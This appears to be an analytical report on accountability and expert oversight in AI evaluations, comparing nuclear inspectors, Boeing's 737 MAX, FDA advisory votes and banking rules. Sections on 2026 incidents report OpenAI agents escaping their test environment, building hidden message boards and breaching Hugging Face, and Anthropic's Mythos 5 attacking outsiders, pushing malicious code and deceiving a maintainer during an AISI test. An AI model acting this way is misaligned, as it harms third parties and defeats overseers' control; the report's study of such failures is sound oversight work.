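| 1988 | 5 years, as a desired maximum | 20% to 40% |
| 1998 (planned pilot) | 7 years | 14% to 29% |

The NRC restored the five-year limit in 1988 to protect objectivity, bring a fresh perspective to each plant and build a pool of experienced staff for its other offices. The seven-year pilot began as a way to save $1.75 million in moving costs.

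Many inspectors never reached the limit. In November 1997 residents had been at their current plant for an average of only 1.36 years, down from 1.79 in 1994, so a typical resident could still have been learning. If postings were all equally long and began at evenly spaced times, each would have lasted about 2.7 years, and learning would have taken up 37% to 74% of it. Senior residents had been at their plants for an average of 2.13 years.

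The share of inspectors leaving the programme had doubled, from 11.0% in the 1994 financial year to 22.3% in 1997. Of the 39 who left in 1997, 22 moved to other NRC jobs and 17 left the agency, only one of them to retire. The NRC could not train replacements fast enough, and it often sent trainees to a plant within six months of hiring them. Callan does not blame the five-year rule for the departures, and promotions clearly played a part. A longer limit would have done little for plants whose inspectors were already leaving after two or three years.

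By 2024 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had 119 resident inspectors at 57 locations, down from the usual 170 to 175 in the mid-1990s, partly because plants had closed. In August 2024 the commissioners requested a comparison with other agencies. The resulting report, *Benchmarking*, does not give the current turnover rate for resident inspectors, but it reports that many of the other agencies have similar difficulty recruiting and keeping people.

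An AI assessment is much shorter. Suppose evaluators on a four-month assignment like Apollo's need three weeks to learn the company's systems. They would be below full proficiency for about 18% of the assignment (3 of roughly 17 weeks). That looks better than the nuclear figures, but the three weeks are an assumption, and an AI company changes far faster than a power plant. If the company changed its model or monitoring halfway through and the evaluators needed another week to catch up, the share would rise to about 24%.

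On the same assumption, METR's three-week visit to Anthropic would have consisted entirely of learning, yet METR found several real weaknesses. People who are still learning can do useful work, and a newcomer may question something that everyone else has stopped noticing. But they are less able to tell an overseer with confidence that nothing else is wrong.

### Ways to keep know-how or manage without it

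An inspector who arrives before her predecessor leaves can learn as the weapons designers did, by working beside someone experienced. Two inspectors can achieve something similar by starting at different times. If each serves five years, they start two and a half years apart, and each takes two years to learn the plant, at least one of them always knows it fully. The NRC wanted two resident inspectors at every operating site from about 1980 but could not afford to staff them all. In a series of four-month AI assessments, a three-week handover between teams would add about 18% to the staff time. Handovers would also require planned departures, and in 1997 most American nuclear sites lost at least one inspector. A newcomer may also learn her predecessor's blind spots, much as NASA's managers came to treat foam strikes as routine.

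Keeping technical staff permanently avoids handovers. The US Department of Energy sets no limit on how long its representatives may stay at a nuclear facility, and most stay for their whole careers. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which advises on the safety of nuclear weapons sites, dropped its own limits in 2022 because it thought empty posts were a bigger problem than lost objectivity. Both agencies still have trouble filling these jobs, and the Department of Energy has had to hire contractors.

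The NRC found that none of the other agencies worried about their inspectors' objectivity, but this doesn't show how the inspectors behaved. Time limits don't guarantee honesty either. Gujarat's pollution auditors could not stay with a factory for more than three years in a row, and they still filed false reports. For a public institute, permanent staff whose work outsiders regularly review seem a better choice than frequent rotation. They would have to keep running tests themselves, because permanent employees who only manage contracts lose their skills, just as those who leave do. People also lose skills during a cooling-off period.

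Shared testing software can preserve the written parts of a method, such as the questions and scoring rules. In early 2025, Singapore's AI safety institute and other governments' institutes ran a joint exercise that used Singapore's Moonshot platform to test two models in ten languages. The software could not replace a reader's judgement of whether a score made sense. In a later exercise on AI agents, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model, and in most risk categories they did worst on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An overseer who saw only the automated scores would not have known that the Kiswahili results were less reliable than most others.

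Reporting standards try to give overseers what they need without making them experts. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues developed with advice from 23 experts in government, companies and research, covers written tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Its 28 criteria ask, among other things, for these details:

- what danger the test relates to, and what score would raise or rule out concern
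- a sample question and answer
- how the testers graded the answers, and how far the graders agreed
- which version of the model they tested, with which safeguards on, and how they tried to get its best performance
- how human experts did on the same test
- how long anyone had to interpret the results before release, and who disagreed about them

Reed and colleagues checked the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard published after all three. Of its 23 criteria, 16 were met fully or in part by at least one report, and the other seven by none. No report included a sample question or a full account of elicitation. Anthropic, for instance, reported a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers could not tell whether it tested memory or planning. Companies could easily fix some of these gaps by copying one another.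 Google's report gave margins of error for its virology test but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no margins of error.

STREAM also asks companies to predict how their models will perform in the near future and to state what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong. These may be the most useful criteria for someone without technical training. An executive who cannot follow a virologist's method can still see, six months later, that the virologist predicted a score of 40% and the next model got 70%. After a few such misses, the executive would have good reason to doubt the virologist's judgement. None of the three reports specified what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong.

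McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the standard has limits. It measures how well a company describes its test, so a bad test with a thorough description would score highly. Some details are also too dangerous to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on reporting biological tests would generally share detailed methods only within trusted networks, and restrict a model's specific weaknesses even further. STREAM would have an independent body, such as a public institute, review the missing details and vouch for them in the report. That helps the overseer only if the body has people who can judge those details.

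Another remedy is to have two people judge the same evidence independently, as Reed and colleagues did for most tests. Two of them read each report separately and wrote down a judgement and a reason for every criterion, because even a detailed scoring guide left room for subjective judgement. All three then met to discuss disagreements, voted on the few they could not resolve, and sent the results to the companies for comment. An overseer could use the same method. If two virologists read a test result independently and only one finds it reassuring, the head of releases learns that the evidence is weaker than either report alone would suggest, and he can ask each to respond to the other. But every second reader has to come from the same small group of specialists.

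### Who gets the practice

The evidence that AI evaluators are scarce is mostly indirect. METR and Redwood Research, for example, had to leave much of their analysis at OpenAI to AI agents that were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues list evaluators' capacity among the factors that will determine how long assessments can last, and they expect that several organisations may have to pool their staff to cover the harder subjects. This suggests that permanent teams, overlapping postings and second readers would all compete for the same few evaluators, though it doesn't show how many more the field needs.

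Governments could train more specialists by testing models together. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who did what in three joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes. The exercises were a pilot in November 2024, a test of several languages and of hacking skills in February 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025. For each kind of work, the table gives the number of exercises in which the published reports record it.

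| Institute | Took part | Led or designed new parts | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Kenya | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the July exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Kenyan staff wrote the analysis for Kiswahili and appear as co-authors. They therefore contributed to the science, but have no recorded practice in getting a model to perform. Money alone does not explain why Kenya ran no models, since Canada ran none either. Adan and colleagues caution that the reports may leave out some work, and that Canada and Kenya may have chosen their roles.

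The EU's AI Office, by contrast, ran hacking tests in July 2025 but designed no new ones. Of the ten, it has the clearest legal power to act on what a test finds, so its staff may have to defend a result in a dispute with a company. Running someone else's test is good practice for that, but they would find it easier to defend a test if they had also decided what it should measure.

Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that a lack of computers was not always the obstacle. In one, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans to researchers in Spain, who designed the study and did the analysis on a single ordinary graphics card. The hospitals lacked expertise, institutional support and a say in the design. By contrast, the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI ran its own study of speech recognition with about 20 hours of grant-funded computing.

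Adan and colleagues recommend that every institute in a joint exercise have direct access to the models and lead at least one part. This would make the exercises slower and probably less consistent, because some institutes would be learning as they went. But more governments would employ someone who had got a test wrong and found out why, and who could warn a minister when another country's result looked too good.

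## Who answers when many people contributed?

Joint exercises and second readers bring more people into each evaluation, which adds knowledge but can also cause two problems. Before a decision, someone who has noticed something wrong may say nothing because she expects a colleague to raise it. After a bad decision, so many people have contributed that nobody seems to deserve much of the blame. A company could solve either problem and still have the other. Its staff might speak up readily but leave no record of who said what, or they might keep thorough records but still not speak up.

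### Blaming everyone or blaming the boss

Thompson, the political theorist who described the problem of many hands in 1980, considered two common ways of assigning blame and rejected both.

One answer is to blame whoever is in charge, whatever she knew. The public then always knows whom to question. But junior officials make choices of their own, which a leader often could not have known about or prevented. Thompson also noticed that accepting "full responsibility" can be a ritual. It may have no consequences for the leader, and it discourages further questions about who did what.

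The other option is to blame the whole group. This treats an official who pushed for the decision the same as one who argued against it. If people blame the organisation's culture instead, no individual has to explain anything, and a parliament cannot question or dismiss a culture.

Thompson preferred to judge each person separately. He asked whether what she did or failed to do helped cause the outcome, and whether she acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance excused her only if nobody could reasonably have expected her to know better. He rejected the excuse that someone else would have done the same.

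Suppose the hypothetical company releases its model after a test in which the engineer left a filter on, and the model then helps someone make a dangerous virus. The engineer, the statistician and the head of releases can all be to blame at once. The engineer is at fault if checking the filters was part of his job. The statistician is partly at fault if she could foresee that the head of releases would misread "no significant difference" and did not warn him. The head of releases is at fault if he never asked how large an effect the trial could have missed.

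### The volunteer's dilemma

In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann published a model of why people who all know about a problem might each leave it to the others. Suppose *n* specialists have noticed the same flaw in a test. Any of them can report it, but whoever does takes on a personal burden *c*, such as an argument with a manager. If at least one reports it, the company fixes the flaw and each specialist gains a benefit *b*, which is larger than *c*. If nobody does, none of them gains anything.

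Call the chance that any one specialist stays silent *q*. Someone who speaks up gains *b* − *c* for certain. Someone who stays silent gains *b* only if at least one of the other *n* − 1 people speaks, which has a probability of 1 − *q*^(*n* − 1). If speaking paid better, everyone would speak, and each would then do better to save the cost. If silence paid better, nobody would speak, and each would then do better to report the flaw. So if they all behave alike, their behaviour is stable only when the two choices pay the same:

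*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*n* − 1))

This simplifies to *q*^(*n* − 1) = *c*/*b*, so *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1)). Nobody speaks if all *n* stay silent. The chance of that is *q*^*n*, or

(*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

The table shows the results when speaking up costs a tenth of what each person gains from it.

| People who know | Chance that a given person stays silent | Chance that nobody speaks |
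|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 56% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 77% | 7.7% |

A specialist who knows she is alone always speaks, because *b* is larger than *c*. As the group grows, the chance that nobody speaks rises toward *c*/*b*, which is 10% here. If the company halved *c* for a group of ten, the chance that nobody speaks would fall from 7.7% to 3.6%.

The model assumes that one report is always enough, and that everyone has noticed the flaw and knows the others have too. They all face the same cost and benefit, decide at the same time without conferring, and care only about their own gain. Real specialists talk to one another, and some would report a flaw on principle. The model also leaves out the main reason for adding reviewers, which is that one may notice what the others have missed.

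Experiments support only part of Diekmann's model. Goeree, Holt and Smith reported in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (2017) that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the model predicts. But the model also predicts that larger groups will more often have no volunteers at all, and the experiments found the opposite. It is therefore safer to conclude that each person is less willing to speak up in a larger group than to conclude that larger groups more often stay silent.

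Assigning the duty to one person changes what everyone expects. The model has other stable outcomes, in which exactly one person speaks and the rest stay quiet, but without an agreement nobody knows who that person is. If the company announces that the statistician must report flaws, her colleagues will leave it to her, and she knows they will. She gains *b* − *c* by speaking and nothing by staying silent, so she speaks without the company having to threaten her.

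This stops working if speaking up harms her more than it benefits her. Preventing an epidemic benefits millions of people, but her share of that benefit may be smaller than the damage to her career. The company would then have to protect her, which lowers *c*, or penalise her silence by more than *c* − *b*. Her colleagues should also keep the right to report, because she might miss the flaw.

### Mice, money and groups of eight

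People may also behave worse when they think their own choice makes no difference. Falk, Neuber and Szech tested this in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). A person is pivotal if the outcome depends on her choice. Participants could take 10 euros and have a laboratory mouse killed, or refuse the money and save the mouse.

When each participant decided alone about one mouse, 46% took the money. Other participants decided at the same time in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if even one member took the money. About 59% of these participants took it. Those who thought their choice was less likely to matter were more likely to accept. A single choice did seldom matter, because if each of the other seven members accepts with a probability of 59%, the chance that all seven refuse is about 1 in 500. The researchers found the same effect in a second experiment, with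 a choice about a charity, and it grew when participants repeated the task.

The 13-percentage-point difference is substantial, but nearly half the participants took the money when they alone decided the outcome. Assigning responsibility clearly would therefore not make everyone behave well.

The experiment also suggests that the rule for approval matters as much as the number of people involved. One person's consent was enough to cause the harm, much as it would be in a company where any of several managers could approve a release. A manager might reason that a colleague would sign anyway, the excuse Thompson rejected. If every manager had to sign, one refusal would always stop the release, so none could say that refusing was pointless. Each might still leave it to someone else to refuse, as in Diekmann's model.

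### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers do some certification work on its behalf. Boeing paid and managed the engineers, known as authorised representatives, who checked its designs for the FAA. The 737 MAX had new flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

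*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly. The pilot considered the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew of the session, and none of them told the FAA.

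This looks like the volunteer's dilemma, since any of the four could have reported the result and speaking up was risky. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the representatives who replied had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. But the comparison may not fit, because some of the four may have thought that Boeing's designers had dealt with the problem, or that reporting it was not part of their role.

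The FAA could have acted too, since it had the authority to ground the fleet. After the first crash, it estimated that without a fix the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It allowed flights to continue while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months later. Boeing's silence explains why the FAA certified the aircraft without understanding the software, but not why FAA managers let the aircraft keep flying once they had that estimate.

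Boeing was held accountable mostly as a company. In 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of defrauding the FAA, and most of that was compensation for airlines. The board had dismissed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, and he left with about $62 million. Prosecutors tried only one person, former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, whom they accused of misleading FAA officials about the software. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the software's expanded role and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours.

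In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each representative individually and to give representatives advisers within the agency. It also set penalties for managers who interfere with the representatives' work. In Diekmann's model, these measures reduce what representatives stand to lose by speaking up. An AI company's staff would need similar protection if a regulator relied on their tests, because the company would still decide their pay and promotion.

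### What OpenAI's staff saw in May

OpenAI had about two months of warning before its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Accounts differ on whether it understood the first warning, which matters for blame. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI reported that it saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation run. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that engineers did not understand what the unauthorised traffic meant until the July audit.

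On the first account, somebody chose to continue despite a known escape, while on the second, engineers misjudged an odd signal. Both could be true, because different people may have known different things. Under Thompson's test, the engineers' ignorance would excuse them only if they could not reasonably have been expected to investigate further. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, which makes that excuse harder to accept for the company as a whole.

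Someone at OpenAI had the authority to intervene. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how the company rebuilt an internal service the agents had been using and wiped the message board they had been communicating on. CyberScoop reports that evaluations resumed on 7 July, and within days the agents had built another board. Staff had repaired the service without addressing why the agents had misused it.

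Even when the attack became public, OpenAI did not recognise it as its own. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, sets out the sequence:

- **16 July.** Hugging Face disclosed an attack by autonomous AI agents. OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it was affected.
- **19 July.** OpenAI identified an attack on one of its internal systems, linked it to its cybersecurity evaluations and began cancelling the affected credentials.
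- **20 July.** OpenAI asked Hugging Face for help to cancel some Hugging Face credentials that it had found during its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

The number of people involved does not seem to explain the delay. CyberScoop reports that the model mainly responsible was internal and that only a few staff used it, for research. In May, the information seems to have been scattered, with no one responsible for putting it together. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails in the company's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe, so OpenAI had a suitable tool but was not using it where it was needed. OpenAI now plans to centralise its incident response, which would make one group responsible for putting such information together.

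OpenAI answered with its own 37-page report and a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Those dates cover much of what the agents did, but not what staff saw in May. Readers therefore have to rely on OpenAI's own account of the period that matters most for deciding who was at fault.

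### AISI's test of July 2026

In the same month, models attacked real people and organisations during a test by the British government's AISI, which had set them a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a model took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. Nine of the 10 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst run, the model tried to get harmful code into a real software project and deceived the project's maintainer. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

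AISI and Anthropic each controlled part of what went wrong.

| Part of the test | Who controlled it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | AISI | Switched on deliberately, as was standard in its cyber tests |
| Filters against cyber misuse | The developers, who let AISI disable them | Switched off deliberately, to measure the models' full abilities |
| Instructions | AISI | In some runs they wrongly ruled out the intended solution, and they never told the models to leave outsiders alone |
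| Monitoring | AISI | General security monitoring only, with nothing designed to watch the test as it ran |
| The model's training | Anthropic | The model pursued its task at the expense of real people |

The behaviour began on 25 July, and nobody at AISI appears to have known about it until the security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff then ended every run within about an hour. At Boeing and OpenAI, by contrast, staff had seen a warning and did too little about it. But AISI was unaware partly because it had chosen to run the test without dedicated monitoring. The institute admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.

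Experts disagreed about how bad a mistake this was. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who said that missing monitoring was the common failure in that summer's incidents and that "you just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo, called AISI's test "good science and reasonable practice", but agreed that monitoring should have been in place from the start. Both men faulted the missing monitoring, for which AISI alone was responsible.

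On 23 October both organisations published studies of why the model had acted as it did. In AISI's study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the worst run in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that its target was a real person outside the test. Even with 16 such additions, the model continued in every run, although it usually said that an attack would harm a real person when they asked it directly. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

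This suggests that better instructions from AISI would have helped but not fully solved the problem, which puts more of the responsibility on training. Anthropic was responsible for its own model, but the fault does not seem unique to its methods, since most of the other models tested, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, also continued in situations they described as harmful.

The institute could not take the question much further. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task, but they call their evidence indirect because they lacked information about the training. Anthropic has that information, but it has an interest in the answer. AISI has an interest too, because blaming the model's training makes AISI's own arrangements look less important. To its credit, AISI (2026) wrote alongside the study that test environments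 must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states near the start that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Both statements are accurate, and AISI had already made them. The two organisations disagree more about what has happened since. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found far less of this behaviour in newer Claude models. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models recognised a test. If Anthropic is right, it has partly corrected its share of the failure, but if the models only recognised the test, the problem could reappear in ordinary use.

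The two organisations at least worked from the same evidence. They agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the complete records, while a larger group saw redacted versions. AISI is also giving METR the records for an independent review. METR has ties to both organisations, but it did not help set up this test.

No single forum can easily question both AISI and Anthropic about a failure to which both contributed. Parliament can question the technology secretary about AISI, and the EU's AI Office can question Anthropic. Each forum would hear one organisation account for its own part in the failure, but that organisation could blame the rest on the other, over which the forum has little power.

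### Naming an owner in advance

A named owner could prevent problems like AISI's outdated judgement about internet access. If one person had been responsible for that setting and had to reapprove it for each new generation of models, they would have had to ask whether the old reasoning still held. AISI now says that staff must actively justify internet access. It would help to record who accepts the justification and when it expires.

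Britain has tried this remedy in banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Since 2016, banks have had to give regulators a statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. Regulators can penalise a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a failure in their area.

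In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts. Five years later the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had relied on a supplier's assurances of readiness without checking them well enough. An executive who accepts a laboratory's report on an AI model is in much the same position. The standard is useful because an overseer who can't do the specialist's work can still meet it, by asking what the assurance rests on and getting someone competent to check.

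This one fine shows that a regulator could identify one manager's share of a failure involving two companies, but not that the rules made bankers more careful. A test like AISI's would need at least two owners, one for the test environment and another for the model. The institute and the developer would have to agree beforehand who could stop a run, because if an alarm went to both, each might wait for the other to act.

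### Putting disagreement in writing

The British civil service has a strict procedure for overruling an expert adviser on spending. The most senior official in each department answers personally to Parliament for the department's money. If a minister wants to spend money in a way the official considers improper or poor value, the official must ask for a written instruction. The minister then takes responsibility, and the government normally publishes the letters.

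In June 2015 Richard Heaton, the top official at the Cabinet Office, objected in writing to a £3 million grant to the charity Kids Company. Two ministers, Oliver Letwin and Matthew Hancock, instructed him to pay it. The charity closed in August. The exchange of letters showed who had given the warning and who was responsible for overruling it, but both ministers kept their posts.

The procedure also discourages silence, because an official who doesn't object remains answerable for the spending. An AI company could copy this by making its head of safety answer to the board for each release unless she objects in writing. If she objects, the executive would have to reply in writing and answer for the release himself. The company could give the board the full exchange and publish a version without details that would help someone build a weapon. The main danger is that she would object to everything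 to protect herself. The board could discourage that by examining her objections as closely as the executive's replies.

Publishing dissent lets outsiders see that experts disagreed, but it can also make experts less willing to disagree. In 1993 the US Federal Reserve agreed to release transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after five years. Meade and Stasavage concluded in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) that members became less likely to voice disagreement afterwards. It therefore seems better to publish a dissenter's final written reasons than the discussion that led to them, so that people can still raise half-formed doubts in private.

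In an AI evaluation, even leaving a dissent unsigned protects only people with secure jobs, because the team may be so small that everyone can guess who wrote it. Outside evaluators are better placed to publish a dissent, especially if their contract gives them editorial control.

### Reviews after an incident

International rules make prevention the only purpose of air accident investigations and leave blame to others. Pilots and engineers speak more freely to someone who is not trying to punish them. After the 737 MAX crashes, investigators studied the causes while Congress and prosecutors examined who was at fault. AI has no such division. A developer's incident report both explains the failure and defends the developer in public, which gives its writers a reason to be careful about what they admit.

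An outside review can correct for this only if the company does not choose which events the reviewers can examine. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to a week in July. Anthropic accepted broader terms after models in its own cyber tests reached the real internet through a misconfiguration, in incidents separate from AISI's. Anthropic says its agreement gives METR records from beyond the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with the reviewers. The review was initially set to last eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides agreed. Under similar terms, a reviewer at OpenAI could have asked the engineers what they saw in May and whom they told.

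Charnock and colleagues argue that agreeing access in advance would speed up such investigations. It would also help in assigning blame, because a company that has not yet had an incident doesn't know which dates it would want to leave out. Under the agreement, the review could cover events from the earliest warning sign onward, and the reviewers could decide when that was. If a test involved two organisations, both would have to sign so that neither could withhold its part of the evidence.

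### The scapegoat objection

The main objection to naming an owner is that the named person can take blame that belongs to many people. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that when automated systems fail, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over the system.

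In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators criticised the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, for not watching the road, but also found that Uber had assessed risks and supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She was at fault on Thompson's test, but so were people who designed the testing programme, and none of them was prosecuted.

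Forkner's case at Boeing shows the same risk. Prosecutors could point to his messages to the FAA, while the decisions that made the software dangerous were spread across the company. The person who speaks to the regulator leaves the clearest evidence, whether or not she made the important choices. A developer's contact with AISI could easily be in that position.

Refusing to name anyone would not protect such people. Neither Vasquez nor Forkner had been appointed in advance to answer for the whole project, and each became the focus of blame after things went wrong. An owner chosen beforehand can at least refuse the role or demand what it requires. Rosenbacke and colleagues say a name should be recorded so that committees don't hide who made a decision, and that this should not make one person bear the blame for an institution's failure. They want the record to include earlier choices that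 made a release hard to avoid, such as which tests the company ran and which incidents it classed as minor.

Naming an owner would help only if the owner had real authority. Suppose AISI had made a junior researcher responsible for internet access in July. Open access was standard in its cyber tests, and closing it would have made her results harder to compare with earlier ones. Unless she could have closed it over her managers' objections, or forced one of them to overrule her in writing, making her responsible would mostly have protected her managers from blame.

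## Do decision-makers act on expert findings?

A named owner with real authority can still disregard what the specialists found. AI testing is too new to show how often that happens, so the best evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). When the agency faces a hard decision about a drug, it can ask a committee of outside experts, which usually votes in public. FDA officials then decide, and they can go against the vote.

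### How often the FDA follows its advisers

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 advisory committee meetings from 2010 to 2021. By November 2022 the FDA had acted in line with 262 (88%) of the 298 votes that the researchers could compare with a decision.

Some of the 88% agreement would have arisen by chance. Committees favoured approval in 71% of the votes on new drugs, and the FDA approved 78% of the drugs. If the FDA had ignored the votes and approved the same number of drugs at random, its decisions would still have matched the votes about 62% of the time (0.71 × 0.78 + 0.29 × 0.22). The votes help predict the FDA's decisions, but the 88% figure overstates how much.

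An earlier count, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), covers 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from 22% of the recommendations, and in three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than its advisers. Daval and colleagues found instead that the FDA was more often lenient, and they point out that the earlier research followed each decision for only a year. The table applies both cut-offs to Daval and colleagues' figures for new drugs.

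| | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes compared | 215 | 207 |
| FDA approved after a vote against | 8 | 20 |
| FDA did not approve after a vote in favour | 22 | 5 |
| Agreement | 86% | 88% |

After one year, the FDA was stricter in 22 of 30 disagreements, close to the earlier result. By 2022, it was more lenient in 20 of 25. Both studies are probably right, and they differ because the agency later approved some drugs it had first turned down. For approved drugs, the median wait for approval was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one.

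New evidence may have arrived during those 700 days, so a late approval does not always mean that officials overruled the experts. But officials rarely asked the experts to review it. Daval and colleagues found only eight drugs that went back to a committee for a second vote on approval. Six of them had lost the first vote, all eight won the second, and the FDA approved them all. Advisers wanted the FDA to wait for trial results on two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, but it approved both without waiting.

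None of these figures shows that the votes changed anyone's mind. Officials may have found the advice persuasive, or the advisers may have recommended what officials would have done anyway. The agency also writes the questions and chooses most of the cases, so it could have a perfect record of following advice if it consulted its advisers only when it expected them to agree. The share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 55% in 2010 to 6% in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*.

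*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, attributes the decline to strategy, with the FDA using committees for legitimacy and avoiding them before a controversial reversal. That is possible, but Daval and colleagues also mention the cost of meetings, the pandemic and greater reliance on the agency's own reviewers. The 2019 study is somewhat reassuring about motives, since it found that disagreement was more common when the committee itself was divided, and found no measurable effect from media coverage or the advisers' conflicts of interest.

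BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* cites figures from the investment bank Jefferies showing that the FDA went against three of seven advisory committee votes in 2025, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. Seven votes are too few to establish a trend. The agency also held fewer meetings than its 2021 to 2024 average of 12 a year, and that drop may matter more. George Tidmarsh, then the FDA's head of drug evaluation, said in September 2025 that he did not think meetings on individual drugs were needed. A year later, the FDA (2026) was advertising for new committee members and calling the committees a "cornerstone" of its process.

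Following a committee's advice does not always show good judgement, either. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an FDA panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, short chains of amino acids, despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or worked. If the FDA takes that advice, its decision will count as agreement with the panel.

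### Aducanumab

The FDA's best-known departure from a committee's advice was its approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an independent analysis indicated that they would probably fail, but later argued that one had shown a benefit. In November 2020 the FDA put the evidence to its committee on neurological drugs. Ten of the 11 members voted against the drug and the other was uncertain, according to WHYY's *3 experts have resigned from an FDA committee over Alzheimer’s drug approval*.

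Staff of the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees later spent 18 months investigating the events around that vote. Their report, *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), describes at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year to July 2020. The FDA and Biogen then wrote the advisory committee's briefing document together. At one point FDA staff asked Biogen to move a paragraph the agency had drafted into Biogen's section. The document did not adequately convey the doubts of the FDA's statisticians. The FDA's internal review found that its dealings with Biogen before the meeting were appropriate overall, but that a joint document was the wrong choice when the agency's own offices disagreed so much.

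The committee voted no anyway. In April 2021 an internal FDA council also viewed ordinary approval unfavourably. That route requires evidence that a drug helps patients. The agency then switched to accelerated approval, which can rest on an indirect measure that officials think will predict a benefit. The measure here was a reduction in amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain. The FDA had considered the drug under the first standard for nine months, and it spent three weeks on the second before approving it on 7 June.

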